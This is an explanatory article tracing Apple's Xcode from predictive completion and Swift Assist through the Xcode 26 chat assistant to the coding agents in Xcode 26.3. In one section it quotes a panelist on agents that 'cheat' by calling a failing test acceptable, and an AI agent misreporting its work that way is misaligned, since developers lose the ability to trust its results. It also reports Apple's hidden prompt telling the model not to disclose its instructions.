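# How Apple's Xcode went from a coding assistant to coding agents, 2025–2026

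## Xcode and Apple's first AI coding features

Xcode is Apple's free program for writing apps for the iPhone, the Mac and other Apple devices, and it runs only on the Mac. In 2024 Apple announced an AI coding tool called Swift Assist, but never released it. In June 2025 the company announced Xcode 26, with a new chat assistant that sends a developer's code to an outside language model and writes the answer into the project's files. Xcode 26.3, which followed in February 2026, can run coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These programs plan work, edit the project, build and test it, and revisit their own mistakes.

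### What Xcode does

Xcode is a code editor that also covers most of the work before and after writing code. On Xcode's App Store page, Apple describes a single workflow that runs from an app's earliest stages through testing and debugging to distribution to testers and users. Anyone with a free Apple Account can test their own apps on an Apple device, but publishing in the App Store requires membership in the Apple Developer Program.

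An app begins as source files, which are text files of instructions in a programming language. For new Apple apps, that language is usually Swift, which Apple introduced in 2014. Nearly a million apps used it, according to Apple (2024). The code relies heavily on Apple's software development kits (SDKs), which provide ready-made parts for each of its systems, such as scrolling lists and date pickers. Apple releases new SDKs every year, so a language model trained on older code lacks information about the newest parts unless someone supplies their documentation.

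The project is Xcode's record of which files belong to the app and how to turn them into a program. It also holds settings such as the app's name and the oldest version of iOS on which it should run. When two people on a team each add a file, they may end up with conflicting copies of the project file. According to Apple's *Xcode updates*, a project in Xcode 16 can record a whole folder by its path instead of listing every file inside, which avoids many of these conflicts. Two years later, in Xcode 27.2, Apple introduced a project format that people can read and edit more easily.

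An app can fail because a permission setting is missing from its project, and rewriting the source code won't fix it. An app that uses a protected Apple service, such as the store of a user's health data, needs an entitlement, which is a declaration in the project. Without it, the app's requests to that service fail. For private resources such as the camera, the settings must include a sentence telling the user why the app wants access. Without that sentence, the app crashes when it tries to use the camera. Since Xcode 26, the debugger, the part of Xcode for tracing faults in a running app, has taken the developer straight to the pane where the sentence belongs.

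Building an app turns its source files into something a device can run. A compiler translates the code and reports anything it cannot translate, such as a misspelled name or text where a number belongs. Swift 6, which arrived with Xcode 16, added checks for data races, faults in which two parts of a program use the same piece of memory at the same moment. Building therefore catches some errors, but it cannot show whether the app does what its author wanted. Developers check that with tests, short pieces of code that run part of the app and compare the result with the expected one. Xcode can run the same test over a series of values, and it can record a person's taps through the interface and turn them into a test.

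Developers can see what the app looks like in a preview or the simulator. A preview shows part of the interface beside the code without launching the whole app, and the developer can click and type in it. The simulator runs the entire app on an imitation iPhone or iPad in a window on the Mac. In Xcode 27, Apple brought simulated and real devices together in Device Hub.

Developers using Xcode spend most of their day in a loop. They change a few lines of code, build, fix the errors, check the preview and run the tests, then start again when they find another problem. Apple's AI features differ mainly in how much of this loop they take over. The two that Apple announced in 2024 only helped with writing code.

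### Language models, context and tools

A language model, such as GPT or Claude, is a system that produces text or code in response to text. It has learned from a very large amount of writing, including program code, and it builds an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. The resulting code is often correct, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, a model can write syntactically correct Swift that calls a function that has never existed.

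Context is the text a model receives with a request. It includes the developer's question and whatever the surrounding program attaches, such as the open file, an error message or the earlier conversation. The model has only this text and its training to work from, so if the cause of a bug is in a file that nobody attached, the model can only guess. The amount of text that fits is also limited, so for a large project a person or a program has to choose what to include.

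A tool is an operation that a model can request, such as building the project or searching the documentation. The model writes the request in an agreed format, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. A model with a build tool can learn from the compiler's error message that a function it used does not exist. Apple described no such tools when it announced its 2024 features.

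### Predictive code completion

Apple presented both features on 10 June 2024, at the opening of WWDC, its annual developer conference. Predictive code completion was the more modest of the two. Xcode had long been able to complete a half-typed name, but the new feature suggests code the developer has not written yet, based on nearby function names and comments. It uses a model that Apple trained specifically for Swift and Apple's SDKs. The model runs on the developer's Mac, so the code stays on the machine and the feature works without an internet connection.

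John Voorhees, a journalist who saw the demonstration that day, described it in MacStories' *A Look at Code Completion and Swift Assist Coming in Xcode 16*. An Apple representative was working on a simple restaurant app with a menu. As the representative typed, Xcode suggested names that suited a menu, such as Name, Price and Calories, and filled in the type of value each would hold and the surrounding punctuation. The right suggestion usually appeared after a few characters, and pressing Tab accepted it. When a suggestion was wrong, typing a little more corrected it. Apple chose the example, though, and the contents of a menu are especially easy to predict.

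Voorhees also asked about the training data and got a vague answer. Apple said it had not trained the model on code from the developers who use it, and that it was authorized to use the code it did train on. Voorhees was sure that the training code was not Apple's internal code. Apple updates the model separately from Xcode, so suggestions can change between Xcode releases.

Apple released Xcode 16 with predictive code completion on 16 September 2024. According to Apple's *Xcode 16 Release Notes*, the feature requires macOS 15 and a Mac with Apple silicon (Apple's own processors instead of Intel's). It is not supported in virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one.

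Opinions of the code completion varied. In *Whither Swift Assist?*, the Mac developer Michael Tsai (2025) quoted another developer, Thomas Ricouard, who thought the local model "not that great" and preferred GitHub's Xcode extension. A reader replied to Tsai that the completions had been very helpful with rarely used parts of Apple's SDKs. Both were personal impressions, and neither was based on measurements. Apple kept the feature, and for Xcode 26 it made the completions faster and had them draw on more of the developer's code. They still ran on the Mac.

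### Swift Assist

Swift Assist was more ambitious. It would write code from a request typed in ordinary English at the bottom of the Xcode window, or from a comment already in the file. Apple called it "a companion for all of a developer's coding tasks" and promised that it would be up to date with the latest SDKs and Swift features, so that its code would fit the project. Developers could explore an unfamiliar framework or try out an idea with a single request.

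The model was too large to run on a developer's Mac, so developers would have to send their code to the cloud. Apple said it would use the code only to process their requests, would never store it on servers and would not train machine learning models on it. John Gruber (2025), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, understood the cloud to mean Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built to handle AI requests privately, though Apple mentioned only "the cloud" in its announcement.

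According to the German technology site heise's *Swift Assist* (2025), developers liked the privacy promise and thought it made sense for Apple to build such a tool. General language models learn from whatever code is on the web, while Apple has inside knowledge of its programming language and its interface toolkit, SwiftUI. One developer on Apple's support forums complained that other companies' models could not really help with SwiftUI problems and that only Apple had the data to do better.

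Apple showed the press a tool with a narrower scope than "all of a developer's coding tasks". Voorhees saw Swift Assist live on the day of the announcement and found the results impressive. MacStories also reported that it took several seconds to answer, noticeably longer than code completion, and that Apple had designed it for prototypes, new ideas and learning, not for writing a full, complex app. In MacStories' *Swift Assist, Part Deux* (2025), Voorhees recalled asking at the 2024 briefing whether the tool could modify several files in a project at once and being told that it could not.

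Working in only one file is a severe limit. Adding one screen to an app can require a new file for the screen, a change to the file that defines the data, and another change to the file that contains the button that opens the screen. The developer still has to work out the edits to the other files and make them by hand. By 2025, Voorhees considered the version from the briefing rudimentary compared with products such as Cursor, a code editor built around AI.

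Nobody outside Apple could find out how much the limit mattered in practice, because Xcode 16 came out in September 2024 without Swift Assist, and so did the updates that followed. By March 2025, three months before the next WWDC, people had begun to ask about it. Tsai pointed out that the feature had never appeared even in a pre-release beta. Apple had not said that it was postponed or cancelled, and the release notes did not mention it. Xcode 16.3 was in testing at the time, and its first beta, dated 21 February in the unofficial list at Xcode Releases, did not include Swift Assist either. One of Tsai's readers had assumed that the feature was already in Xcode but was too inconsequential to notice.

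Gruber took up the question on 13 March and compared Swift Assist with the rest of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features. Apple had recently delayed its more personal version of Siri, and Xcode followed the same pattern: code completion had shipped, but the more ambitious Swift Assist had not. Gruber also asked whether Swift Assist had ever worked. He had arrived late to the 2024 briefing and taken unusually terse notes, and he could not remember whether Apple had shown it running or had shown only code completion. Two days later he had learned that Apple demonstrated it at WWDC and again since, under non-disclosure agreements. Voorhees's report from the day of the WWDC demonstration is consistent with this. So a working version of some kind existed, and Apple either chose not to release it or could not make it good enough to release.

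The developers Tsai and heise quoted were impatient, partly because other coding tools had advanced. Ricouard wrote that generating Swift code from a prompt might have been impressive in 2024 but had since become basic. According to heise, a developer on Apple's forums called code completion alone a joke compared with Microsoft's Copilot.

At WWDC in June 2025, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had "expanded" its vision for Swift Assist and would let developers bring a language model of their choice into Xcode (9to5Mac, *Beyond ChatGPT*, 2025). The result was the Xcode 26 assistant, which can change several files. Voorhees noticed that the name Swift Assist was missing from Apple's press release.

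### Release dates

Apple normally announces a new Xcode in June, gives developers betas over the summer and then a near-final "release candidate", and releases the finished version in September. Xcode's version number jumped from 16 to 26 because Apple began in 2025 to name its systems after the coming year.

Most of the dates below come from Apple's announcements and the version history on its *Xcode* page. The date of the second release candidate for Xcode 26.3 comes from iClarified's *Apple Seeds Xcode 26.3 RC 2 With Claude 4.6 Support [Download]* (2026). Dates marked "by" are those of posts in which Tsai quoted Apple's release notes (*Xcode 26.6*, *Xcode 27* and *Xcode 27.2*, all 2026), so Apple may have released those versions slightly earlier.

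- **10 June 2024:** Apple announces Xcode 16, with predictive code completion and Swift Assist.
- **16 September 2024:** Xcode 16 comes out, without Swift Assist.
- **9 June 2025:** Apple (2025) announces Xcode 26.
- **15 September 2025:** Xcode 26 comes out.
- **3 February 2026:** Developers get the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3, which Apple announces in *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026).
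- **20 February 2026:** A second release candidate follows.
- **26 February 2026:** The final version of Xcode 26.3 comes out.
- **8 June 2026:** Apple (2026) announces Xcode 27.
- **By 26 June 2026:** Xcode 26.6 comes out. It adds Google's Gemini and support for the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard by which an editor such as Xcode hosts an agent made by someone else.
- **By 15 September 2026:** Xcode 27 comes out.
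- **By 30 October 2026:** Xcode 27.2 comes out. It is the current version at the start of December 2026. Xcode 27.3 has been in beta since 3 November, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases Xcode 27.3 Beta With Three New Features* (2026).

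## How the Xcode 26 coding assistant answered a request

The Xcode 26 assistant, which replaced Swift Assist, is a chat panel in Xcode's sidebar. A developer types a question or an instruction, and a language model replies with an explanation, changes to the project's files, or both. In Apple's WWDC presentation *What's new in Xcode 26* (2025), an engineer demonstrated the assistant on an app about landmarks. The engineer first asked where the app displayed favorite collections of landmarks, and the model described the relevant files and linked to them. The engineer then asked it to add ratings to the collections, and next to show the rating in the interface. After the engineer asked the model to "make it go to eleven", the app had eleven stars. The model could work out what "it" meant because each new message included the earlier questions and answers.

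The talk did not cover the text Xcode and the model exchange. By 24 June, two weeks after the announcement, the developer Peter Friese had found a way to read it by routing Xcode's requests through Proxyman, an app that displays other programs' network traffic in readable form. Tsai quoted Friese's findings in an update to *Swift Assist, Part Deux*. Friese concluded that the apparent magic of code-editing tools comes mostly from a set of instructions, a fairly simple loop and a language model, plus a lot of attention to detail.

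Swift with Vincent's *ChatGPT in Xcode 26* gives the full text of one such request and explains how to capture it. Proxyman cannot read traffic from Xcode's built-in ChatGPT connection, so the developer has to add OpenAI's service by hand, like any other provider. The capture therefore shows what Xcode sent to a model added this way, and Apple may have given the built-in ChatGPT somewhat different instructions. The procedure described below is from the 2025 beta, and Apple has since changed parts of it.

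### What Xcode sent with the question

In the Swift with Vincent example, the open file was `MovieViewModel.swift`, part of an app that downloads a list of upcoming films. The developer selected the name `MovieViewModel` and typed "Explain this to me." Xcode then built a message of several hundred words that contained, in order, Apple's instructions to the model, the name and full text of the open file, the selected code and the developer's request.

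Apple used many of the instructions to steer the model toward Apple platforms. It told the model to assume the developer wanted Swift and to favor functions already available on Apple devices. It also told the model to look for clues about which device the app was for, so that the model would not suggest an iPhone-only function for a Mac app.

The instructions also included a short sample of Swift Testing, Apple's newer framework for writing tests. The blog's author had been surprised both that ChatGPT knew about Swift Testing, which models often don't, and that it could not write tests that take arguments, which Xcode repeats over a series of values. The sample contains no such tests. After reading it, the author was fairly sure that the model knew nothing about Swift Testing beyond the sample. If so, a few lines of example code were enough for the model to use a new framework, but only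 the features that the sample showed.

Apple ended by instructing the model to try not to disclose that it had seen this material. The author was disappointed that Apple had left the text out of its documentation, since it contained nothing sensitive and developers could have used it to write better requests. Xcode does have an info button in the conversation that shows what context it sent from the project.

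Xcode sends the file unchanged. The file in the example contained a secret key for an online film database, which the author blacked out for publication.

Developers can influence what Xcode sends with a question. Typing `@` lists the project's files, named pieces of code and current errors, which the developer can select from. Developers can also attach files, including images, and many models can write interface code from a sketch. For a general question about Swift, developers can use a switch to leave project information out of the request.

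### How the model asked for missing code

The film example also shows why one file is often not enough. `MovieViewModel.swift` uses two types, `Movie` and `MovieResponse`, which other files define. A type specifies what a piece of data contains, such as a film's title and release date. If the developer had asked for each film's rating to appear in the list, a model without the definition of `Movie` might have written code that used a rating `Movie` didn't have, or that got the rating's name wrong. Code with either mistake won't build.

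Apple instructed the model not to answer with any code until it had every type it needed. If any were missing, the model was to walk through the solution in as few words as possible, identify the missing types and end its reply with lines such as `##SEARCH: MovieResponse`. It could also search for a phrase or a few keywords. Xcode looked for these lines, searched the project and sent the results to the model, which then continued with the original request. In the WWDC talk, Apple mentioned only that the model can request more information from Xcode while working on an answer.

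This is the loop that Friese described. Search was a tool in its simplest form, a line of text in an agreed format, and it was the only tool whose format appeared in the captured instructions. It let Xcode work on projects far too large to send in full, because the model received only the parts it searched for. But each search added an exchange with the model before the developer saw any code, and the result depended on the model searching for the right thing.

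Searches did not always work well. A developer who posted *Is Xcode Intelligence Ready for Production?* on Apple's forums found the assistant much slower than asking Google's Gemini 3 Pro the same question directly. The assistant also frequently responded that it could not see the code for `ScannerView`, which was part of the project, and the developer often had to ask several times before it found the file. The post was written after the beta, so the search procedure may have changed by then.

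### Why the model returned whole files

Once the model had the code it needed, it could propose changes. For an existing file, Apple required it to write out the entire file, including the unchanged parts, and label it with the file's name. Xcode could then compare the two versions, apply the differences to the project and mark the changed lines in color. For a new file or a general example, the model could write an ordinary snippet without a label.

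Apple has not explained why the model returns complete files, but there is a good practical reason. A model that returns only the changed lines must also indicate where they belong, by line number or by quoting the text they replace. Language models easily miscount lines, and a quotation with one wrong character matches nothing in the file. A complete file avoids both problems because Xcode doesn't need to find where the changes go.

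Because of this method, the model could propose replacing only files that Xcode had already sent it. If it rewrote a file it had never seen, it would have to invent the parts that were supposed to stay the same, and Xcode would overwrite the real code with them. The model could also damage a file it had seen by leaving something out, so Apple instructed it to skip nothing.

This method required the model to write a lot of text. To change three lines in a 600-line file, it had to write all 600, which is 200 times as much as the change itself. A longer answer takes longer to arrive, and providers that charge by use charge for all of it.

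The amount of text per change also grows as the conversation continues, because Xcode sends the earlier messages again with each new one. By the third change to the same file, the conversation contains the original and two revised copies. Over three changes, Xcode sends the file 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 times and receives it three times, for a total of 5,400 lines of text to change nine. For *n* changes, Xcode sends the file *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times and receives it *n* times, so ten changes mean 55 copies sent and ten received. The real numbers would be lower if Xcode dropped old copies from the conversation. The published request is the first in its conversation, so it doesn't show whether Xcode does this.

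Early users ran into limits on the amount of text. In Tsai's *Xcode 26 Announced* (2025), the developer Max Seelemann described using the assistant for real work for two days. With Claude, anything beyond a trivial request soon led to the error "too many tokens per minute" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Seelemann had never had this problem with Claude elsewhere and assumed that Apple could fix it. Repeating whole files would cause this kind of error, although long search results could have contributed.

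Apple acknowledged other weaknesses in its release notes for the seventh beta, which The Tech Outlook's *Apple developers can now log into their Claude account from Xcode* reproduces. The assistant gave inconsistent results when it modified files with thousands of lines, which are the hardest for a model to repeat accurately. It also could not view or modify two files with the same name at once. Projects often contain such files in different folders, and the problem may arise because the model, in the captured format, labeled its new version with a file name but no folder.

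Apple later added a way to edit part of a file, as shown by a bug it fixed in Xcode 26.1.1. *Apple releases Xcode 26.1.1 with coding intelligence improvements*, by Mendes, reports that the assistant's "find text in file" tool sometimes returned the wrong line numbers, which made text replacement fail. Partial edits reduced the need to write out whole files, but they allowed a kind of error that writing out whole files prevents. Apple kept the older method as well, and the instruction files inside Xcode 26.3 still include some versions that require a complete file and others for editing with tools.

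### Coding Tools and error fixes

For small tasks that don't need a conversation in the sidebar, Apple added Coding Tools, a menu that opens next to selected code in the editor. It has buttons for explaining the code, documenting it, and generating a preview or a playground. Developers can type any other request in a text field.

A playground is a short piece of code that Xcode runs by itself, showing the resulting values alongside. Before demonstrating the assistant, the engineer in the WWDC talk wrote one by hand to find out why the landmarks app put the Grand Canyon in China. It showed that the code reading the coordinates dropped the minus sign from the longitude. Later in the talk, Coding Tools generated a similar playground from a single click, and the model could include newly written code because it had the context of the conversation.

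The assistant can also start from an error message. When Xcode finds an error in the code, the developer can click a button to generate a fix, which opens the assistant and gives it the error. In Apple's example, the app tried to show a list of items, but the code lacked a declaration that Swift needed to tell them apart. Xcode reported the error in the file with the list, but the fix belonged in `activity.swift`, which defined the items. The model had code from both files in its context and added the declaration to the right one.

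The same button works for warnings. Apple's engineer admitted to sometimes leaving deprecation warnings unfixed because they cause no immediate trouble. These warnings appear when code uses a function that Apple has replaced. An assistant suits such chores because the developer knows what the result should be but lacks the patience to do the work. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer quoted in *Xcode 26 Announced*, gave the assistant a slightly larger job, which was to display attached images in a private app for browsing old social media posts. The feature had never been worth the trouble before, and the assistant added it.

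### Reviewing and undoing changes

By default, Xcode applies the model's changes as soon as the response is complete. If a developer turns this off, Xcode labels each change as a proposal in the conversation, and the developer decides which ones to apply.

The assistant applies its changes automatically by default, which can surprise users. A commenter on Tsai's *Xcode 26* (2025) asked a question about AppKit, Apple's older framework for Mac interfaces, and got an answer with "heavy hallucination", meaning that the model had made things up. The assistant then applied the invented code to the project. The commenter wondered whether a wrong key or click was to blame, but the assistant needs neither to change code when automatic changes are switched on. The commenter's earlier work was already saved in the project's version history, so the damage was easy to undo, but the commenter went back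 to Xcode 16 anyway.

Xcode has its own protection against such accidents. It saves a snapshot of the code before it applies a change. The developer can open the conversation history, see every line that changed at each stage, and restore any stage. If the model's fourth change is bad, the developer can undo it and keep the results of the first three. Troughton-Smith singled out the history for praise.

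In the seventh beta, the history could wrongly show that a recent conversation had deleted files that had disappeared earlier, and the colored bars beside changed lines could be out of date after the developer reverted a change. Breakpoints, which mark where a running app pauses for inspection, could move when the assistant edited a file. The Cancel button in the status bar sometimes failed to stop the assistant, so the developer had to use the one in the assistant's panel.

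Apple's *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode* describes the history in the current version as a list of the developer's requests with a slider beside it. Moving the slider up removes changes one request at a time, and moving it down restores them. The project needs a repository in Git, a system for recording versions of files, and Xcode offers to create the repository if there is none.

### Choosing a model

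The assistant works with models from different companies, and developers can choose one at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT, which was built in, was the easiest choice from the beginning. Developers could turn it on with a few clicks and make a limited number of requests each day without an account. Signing in with a ChatGPT account raised the limit.

To use other companies' models, the developer had to enter an API key, a code that a provider uses to identify a customer's requests and usually to bill for them by the amount of text. In June 2025 this was also the only way to use Claude. The third choice was a local model, running on the developer's own Mac or private network through a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. The developer then doesn't have to send anything to an outside company, but the model must be small enough for the available hardware.

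Apple added sign-in with a Claude account in the seventh beta, on 28 August 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases Xcode 26 Beta 7 With GPT-5 Support and Claude Integration* (2025). The feature was part of the final release of Xcode 26 in September, but not of the version that Apple had announced at WWDC. Developers with a paid Claude account could now use Claude Sonnet 4 under their existing subscription instead of paying for each request. Anthropic included this in its Pro and Max plans and in the premium seats of its plans for organizations. Use in Xcode counted toward the same limits as use of Claude elsewhere.

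The same beta made GPT-5 the default for the built-in version of ChatGPT, which had previously used only GPT-4.1, according to heise online's *Xcode 26 with GPT-5 and Claude is here*. It also added a second option, "GPT-5 (Reasoning)", that reasons for longer before it answers. The default used the "minimal" reasoning level of OpenAI's service, and the Reasoning option used only the "low" level. In the current version of Xcode, developers can set the level themselves for some models.

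The next day, Dave Verwer, who writes a newsletter for Apple developers, compared the two new models by giving each a few fairly simple tasks that required finding the relevant code and changing it. In *Issue 724*, Verwer (2025) reported that Claude did better. It updated the affected tests with every change and, without being asked, added new ones where the change would otherwise have left code untested. With GPT-5, he had to start a new conversation several times after just a few messages and also got several timeout errors. He called his experience anecdotal and thought overloaded servers might explain the trouble with GPT-5.

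Any other provider can connect if it supports the Chat Completions API, a format that OpenAI introduced and many companies adopted for exchanging messages with a model. Apple's *Setting up coding intelligence* lists the two web addresses that Xcode uses on the provider's server. Xcode fills its menu with the list of available models from the address ending in `/v1/models`. It sends the conversation to the one ending in `/v1/chat/completions`, which returns the model's answer.

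Setting up a provider confused people during the beta. akring-blog's *How to Use Custom LLM Assistants in Xcode 26* describes a problem with OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's usual address ends in `/v1/chat/completions`, and Xcode added `/v1/models` to the end of that, so it requested a page that did not exist. Developers had to enter only the part of the address before `/v1`. Many providers also required the key under a different label from the one Xcode used, so developers had to type in the right label. Apple fixed the connection to OpenRouter in the fourth beta. Google's Gemini did not work at all in the third beta because Google's service did not match the format Xcode required.

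Apple didn't add Gemini until Xcode 26.6, in June 2026. In November 2026 it added GitHub Copilot to the assistant in the beta of Xcode 27.3, according to Releasebot's *Xcode Updates & Release Notes*.

### What the assistant could not do

Even with a better model, the assistant could not build the app, run its tests or use any of the command-line tools that programs such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI use to check their work. This was the problem that bothered experienced users most. Verwer had raised it some weeks earlier and found that it still applied after the August beta. Verwer considered the assistant useful and admitted that it felt strange to criticize something that would have been a huge step forward a year before, but said it "simply can't compete" with a full agent.

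In the example with the list of items, the model could propose a fix because Xcode had already found the error, but it could not check whether the fix worked. The developer had to build the app, look at the result and, if there was a new error, click the button again. A model with access to the build could have gone through several such rounds by itself, but the loop in the Xcode 26 assistant covered only the search for code.

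Anthropic later described the limit similarly, saying that Claude in Xcode 26 could write code, debug and produce documentation, but only for individual requests, one turn at a time.

Seelemann missed the command line for another reason. Cursor's chat could run commands and search with complex text patterns, while Xcode's assistant could not even commit its changes (record them in the project's version history). Seelemann also criticized the ChatGPT version in the first beta for deleting code instead of fixing it and making changes that broke the app. Another developer in Tsai's collection, Colin Cornaby, had used a very similar feature in Microsoft's Visual Studio and found it unhelpful for complex work, except for summarizing code spread over several files. Ricouard used Xcode again for a while because it was easier to try Apple's new features there, but still thought Cursor and Claude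 Code together were much better.

These opinions come from a few very experienced developers, and most date from the first days of a beta. Complaints about the quality of ChatGPT's code soon became much less relevant because Apple replaced the model in August. Verwer's objection lasted longer because it was about what Xcode allowed the model to do, which a new model could not change.

In August 2025, Verwer wondered whether developers would have to wait for Xcode 27 to get something more like an agent. They got it about five months later, when Apple (2026) released the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3. An agent in Xcode can build the app to check its code, then fix errors and warnings without being asked again. It can also ask for permission to use a command-line tool, which provides what Seelemann had found missing. Developers who want to see a design before any code changes can ask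 the agent for a plan to approve.

Xcode 26.5, which came out between the February release and Xcode 26.6 in June, filled two smaller gaps. Previously, developers had to wait for the assistant to finish before sending another message. 9to5Mac's *Xcode 26.5 adds two features that make agentic coding more useful* reported that they can now queue messages while it works. Agents can also ask clarifying questions before they start, so an ambiguous request need not lead to a long series of edits based on the wrong interpretation.

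Apple closed the largest gap by adding agents alongside the chat models rather than giving the chat models more tools. Xcode's settings still list the two separately, and ChatGPT and Claude remain available as plain chat. In its current documentation, Apple describes building, testing and automatic error fixing only for agents. A developer who picks a chat model in the same panel still has to build the app and tell the model what went wrong.

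## What distinguishes a coding agent from a coding assistant

After each action, a coding agent receives the result and chooses its next step without waiting for a new request, whereas a developer using a coding assistant builds the app, reads the errors and decides what to ask for next. Both tools can use the same language model and work in the same Xcode panel. Both can also edit the same files, since the Xcode 26 assistant could already change several files in response to one request.

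Programmers used the word "agent" loosely for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter and having Google's Gemini sort them into 13 groups. Willison, a programmer who writes about large language models (LLMs), settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal gives the loop an end. The definition doesn't specify who sets the goal, since one agent can set it for another.

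In Xcode, the developer gives a coding agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps toward it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likes to describe agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". That description is too vague to distinguish an agent from the Xcode 26 assistant, which also wrote code by itself while the developer waited. It may also suggest that an agent has goals of its own.

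### The model and the program around it

In a coding agent, the program that carries out the model's tool requests also runs the loop. Programmers often call this program a harness, and Apple's engineers have called it a wrapper. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. Codex assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, a description of the folder it is working in and the developer's request.
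2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a request for a tool or a message for the developer.
4. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, adds the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model.
5. If the model returns a message and no tool request, the loop ends and the developer can type again.

In Bolin's example, a developer asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's `README.md` file. The model first requests a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the file's text to the prompt and calls the model again. The developer eventually gets a message that the diagram is in place. OpenAI counts all of this as one turn, and a turn can include hundreds of tool requests.

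The program also has to keep the conversation manageable. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call, so the total text it sends grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, much as it did when the Xcode 26 assistant resent whole files. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation. When the conversation nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A better program can therefore keep an agent working longer with the same model.

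The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, which can happen before the task is finished. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence for Beginners Group Lab*, a question session with the Xcode team in June 2026, a panelist described a kind of "cheating" that can result. An agent that can't get a test to pass may conclude that the failure is acceptable because the test fails only in the debug version of the app and will pass in the released one. The panelist advised developers not to accept this answer from a machine if they wouldn't accept it from a coworker.

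Before Xcode 26.3, developers could use Claude models in the Xcode 26 assistant one request at a time. According to Anthropic's *Apple’s Xcode now supports the Claude Agent SDK* (2026), Xcode 26.3 added the harness (the program around the model) that also runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the command line. Even with the same model, a developer could then have handed over a whole task.

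The model is replaceable too. In the Apple developer forum thread *How can I use private AI agents in Xcode 26.3?*, someone asked how to use an agent without an Anthropic or OpenAI account. An Apple product manager linked to instructions for running Claude Code with a local model through Ollama or LM Studio. This setup keeps Anthropic's loop and tools but replaces the Claude model with the local one.

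### The Landmarks demonstration

*Meet agentic coding in Xcode*, Apple's video about Xcode 26.3, showed the whole process. It used the Landmarks sample app, to which an engineer had added star ratings with the assistant in 2025. This time Ken, who leads the Xcode team, wanted the app to show the weather at each landmark. Ken selected Claude Agent and asked it to get the data from WeatherKit, Apple's weather service, and to create a seven-day forecast with Liquid Glass, the translucent design Apple introduced in 2025.

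The agent first broke the task into smaller steps. It then looked through the project's files and structure to find where the changes belonged. Because the request mentioned Liquid Glass, it searched Apple's documentation, and Xcode returned relevant code samples.

Next, the agent added the entitlement that lets an app use WeatherKit. Ken had not mentioned it, and a build would probably not have shown that it was missing, because the service rejects requests only when the app runs. So the agent could not rely on builds alone and had to use the model's existing knowledge or what it had read.

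The agent then wrote the code that fetches the weather, a view of the current conditions and the seven-day forecast. In total, it created three files with more than 400 lines. It built the project, but the build failed. Xcode gave it a list of the errors, and the agent fixed the code and summarized its changes. Ken opened the app, found the current weather under the landmark's title and tapped it to see the forecast, which contained live data.

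The failed build in the video best shows how an agent differs from an assistant. Much of the earlier work was searching and writing, which an assistant could also have done. The build errors came from code that hadn't existed when Ken typed the request, and the agent used them to choose repairs he could not have specified in advance.

Apple chose the example, and the video doesn't explain what the errors were or how many attempts the repair took. The video shows the agent checking its own work only by building the app. Ken then opened the app and found that the forecast worked. He called the result "a great first draft, ready to review and refine", which is reasonable for code that builds but that nobody has read yet.

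### The same request in the Xcode 26 assistant

A developer could have typed Ken's request into the Xcode 26 assistant, and much of it would probably have gone well. The model would have searched the project for the code that defines a landmark and displays its title. It could then have written the new files and a revised version of the existing view. It would have been able to handle the three files and the 400 lines.

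Liquid Glass might have caused trouble, because the instructions captured from the 2025 beta let the model search the developer's project but did not describe a way to search Apple's documentation. If the model knew too little about the design, the developer would have had to notice, find the right page and attach the relevant part. The developer would also have had to make sure that the project had the entitlement, though the model might have included a reminder in its explanation. Without the entitlement, the app would have built without errors but shown no weather.

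After that, the developer would have started the build, seen it fail, clicked the button to generate a fix and built again. If the code fails to build *r* times before it succeeds, a developer using the assistant starts *r* + 1 builds and sends at least *r* more requests. One failure means two builds and one extra request, which is little work. Five failures mean six builds and five extra requests, and the developer can't leave the desk because each answer arrives quickly.

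In *Issue 716*, Verwer (2025) objected to this slow exchange and quoted Christopher Trott, a developer who had rewritten a 12-year-old iPhone app with Claude Code. The first advantage Trott listed was that Claude Code could read build output and fix its own syntax errors.

Ken said that the weather feature would have taken hours and that the agent finished it in minutes. That is the saving over writing the code by hand. The saving over the Xcode 26 assistant would have been smaller, because the assistant could have written most of the same code. The agent removes what Apple calls "a back and forth between you, Xcode, and the model".

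Some of that exchange remains with an agent, since people change their minds. An agent could have handled the first two of the three requests in the 2025 ratings demonstration as one task. The engineer thought of the third, a joke request for eleven stars, after seeing the result, and would have had to make it separately to an agent too.

### Two borderline cases

The assistant's search for missing code fits Willison's definition surprisingly well, because it used a tool in a loop to reach a goal. So it seems fair to call the Xcode 26 assistant a small agent for finding code. It was not a coding agent, because the loop stopped once the model had written its changes, and Xcode did not send the results of building the app back to the model.

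The one-click error fix comes close to being an agent. It starts with a real error from Xcode and ends with a change to the project. In Apple's 2025 demonstration, the error then disappeared from the editor. This was evidence that the fix had worked, but Xcode showed it to the developer after the model had finished.

A short script that clicked the button after every failed build would turn the same model into a crude agent. The script would not make the model more intelligent, but the developer would no longer have to respond to each error, so a definition based on the model's intelligence doesn't work. The script would also need a rule for when to stop, because it could run forever if two fixes kept undoing each other.

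### Chat mode and agent mode

Xcode still offers both a coding assistant and coding agents. During the June 2026 question session, a developer who said they had connected a local model to Xcode in chat mode, as one of Apple's talks had explained, asked why the result was very different from the one in Apple's demonstrations.

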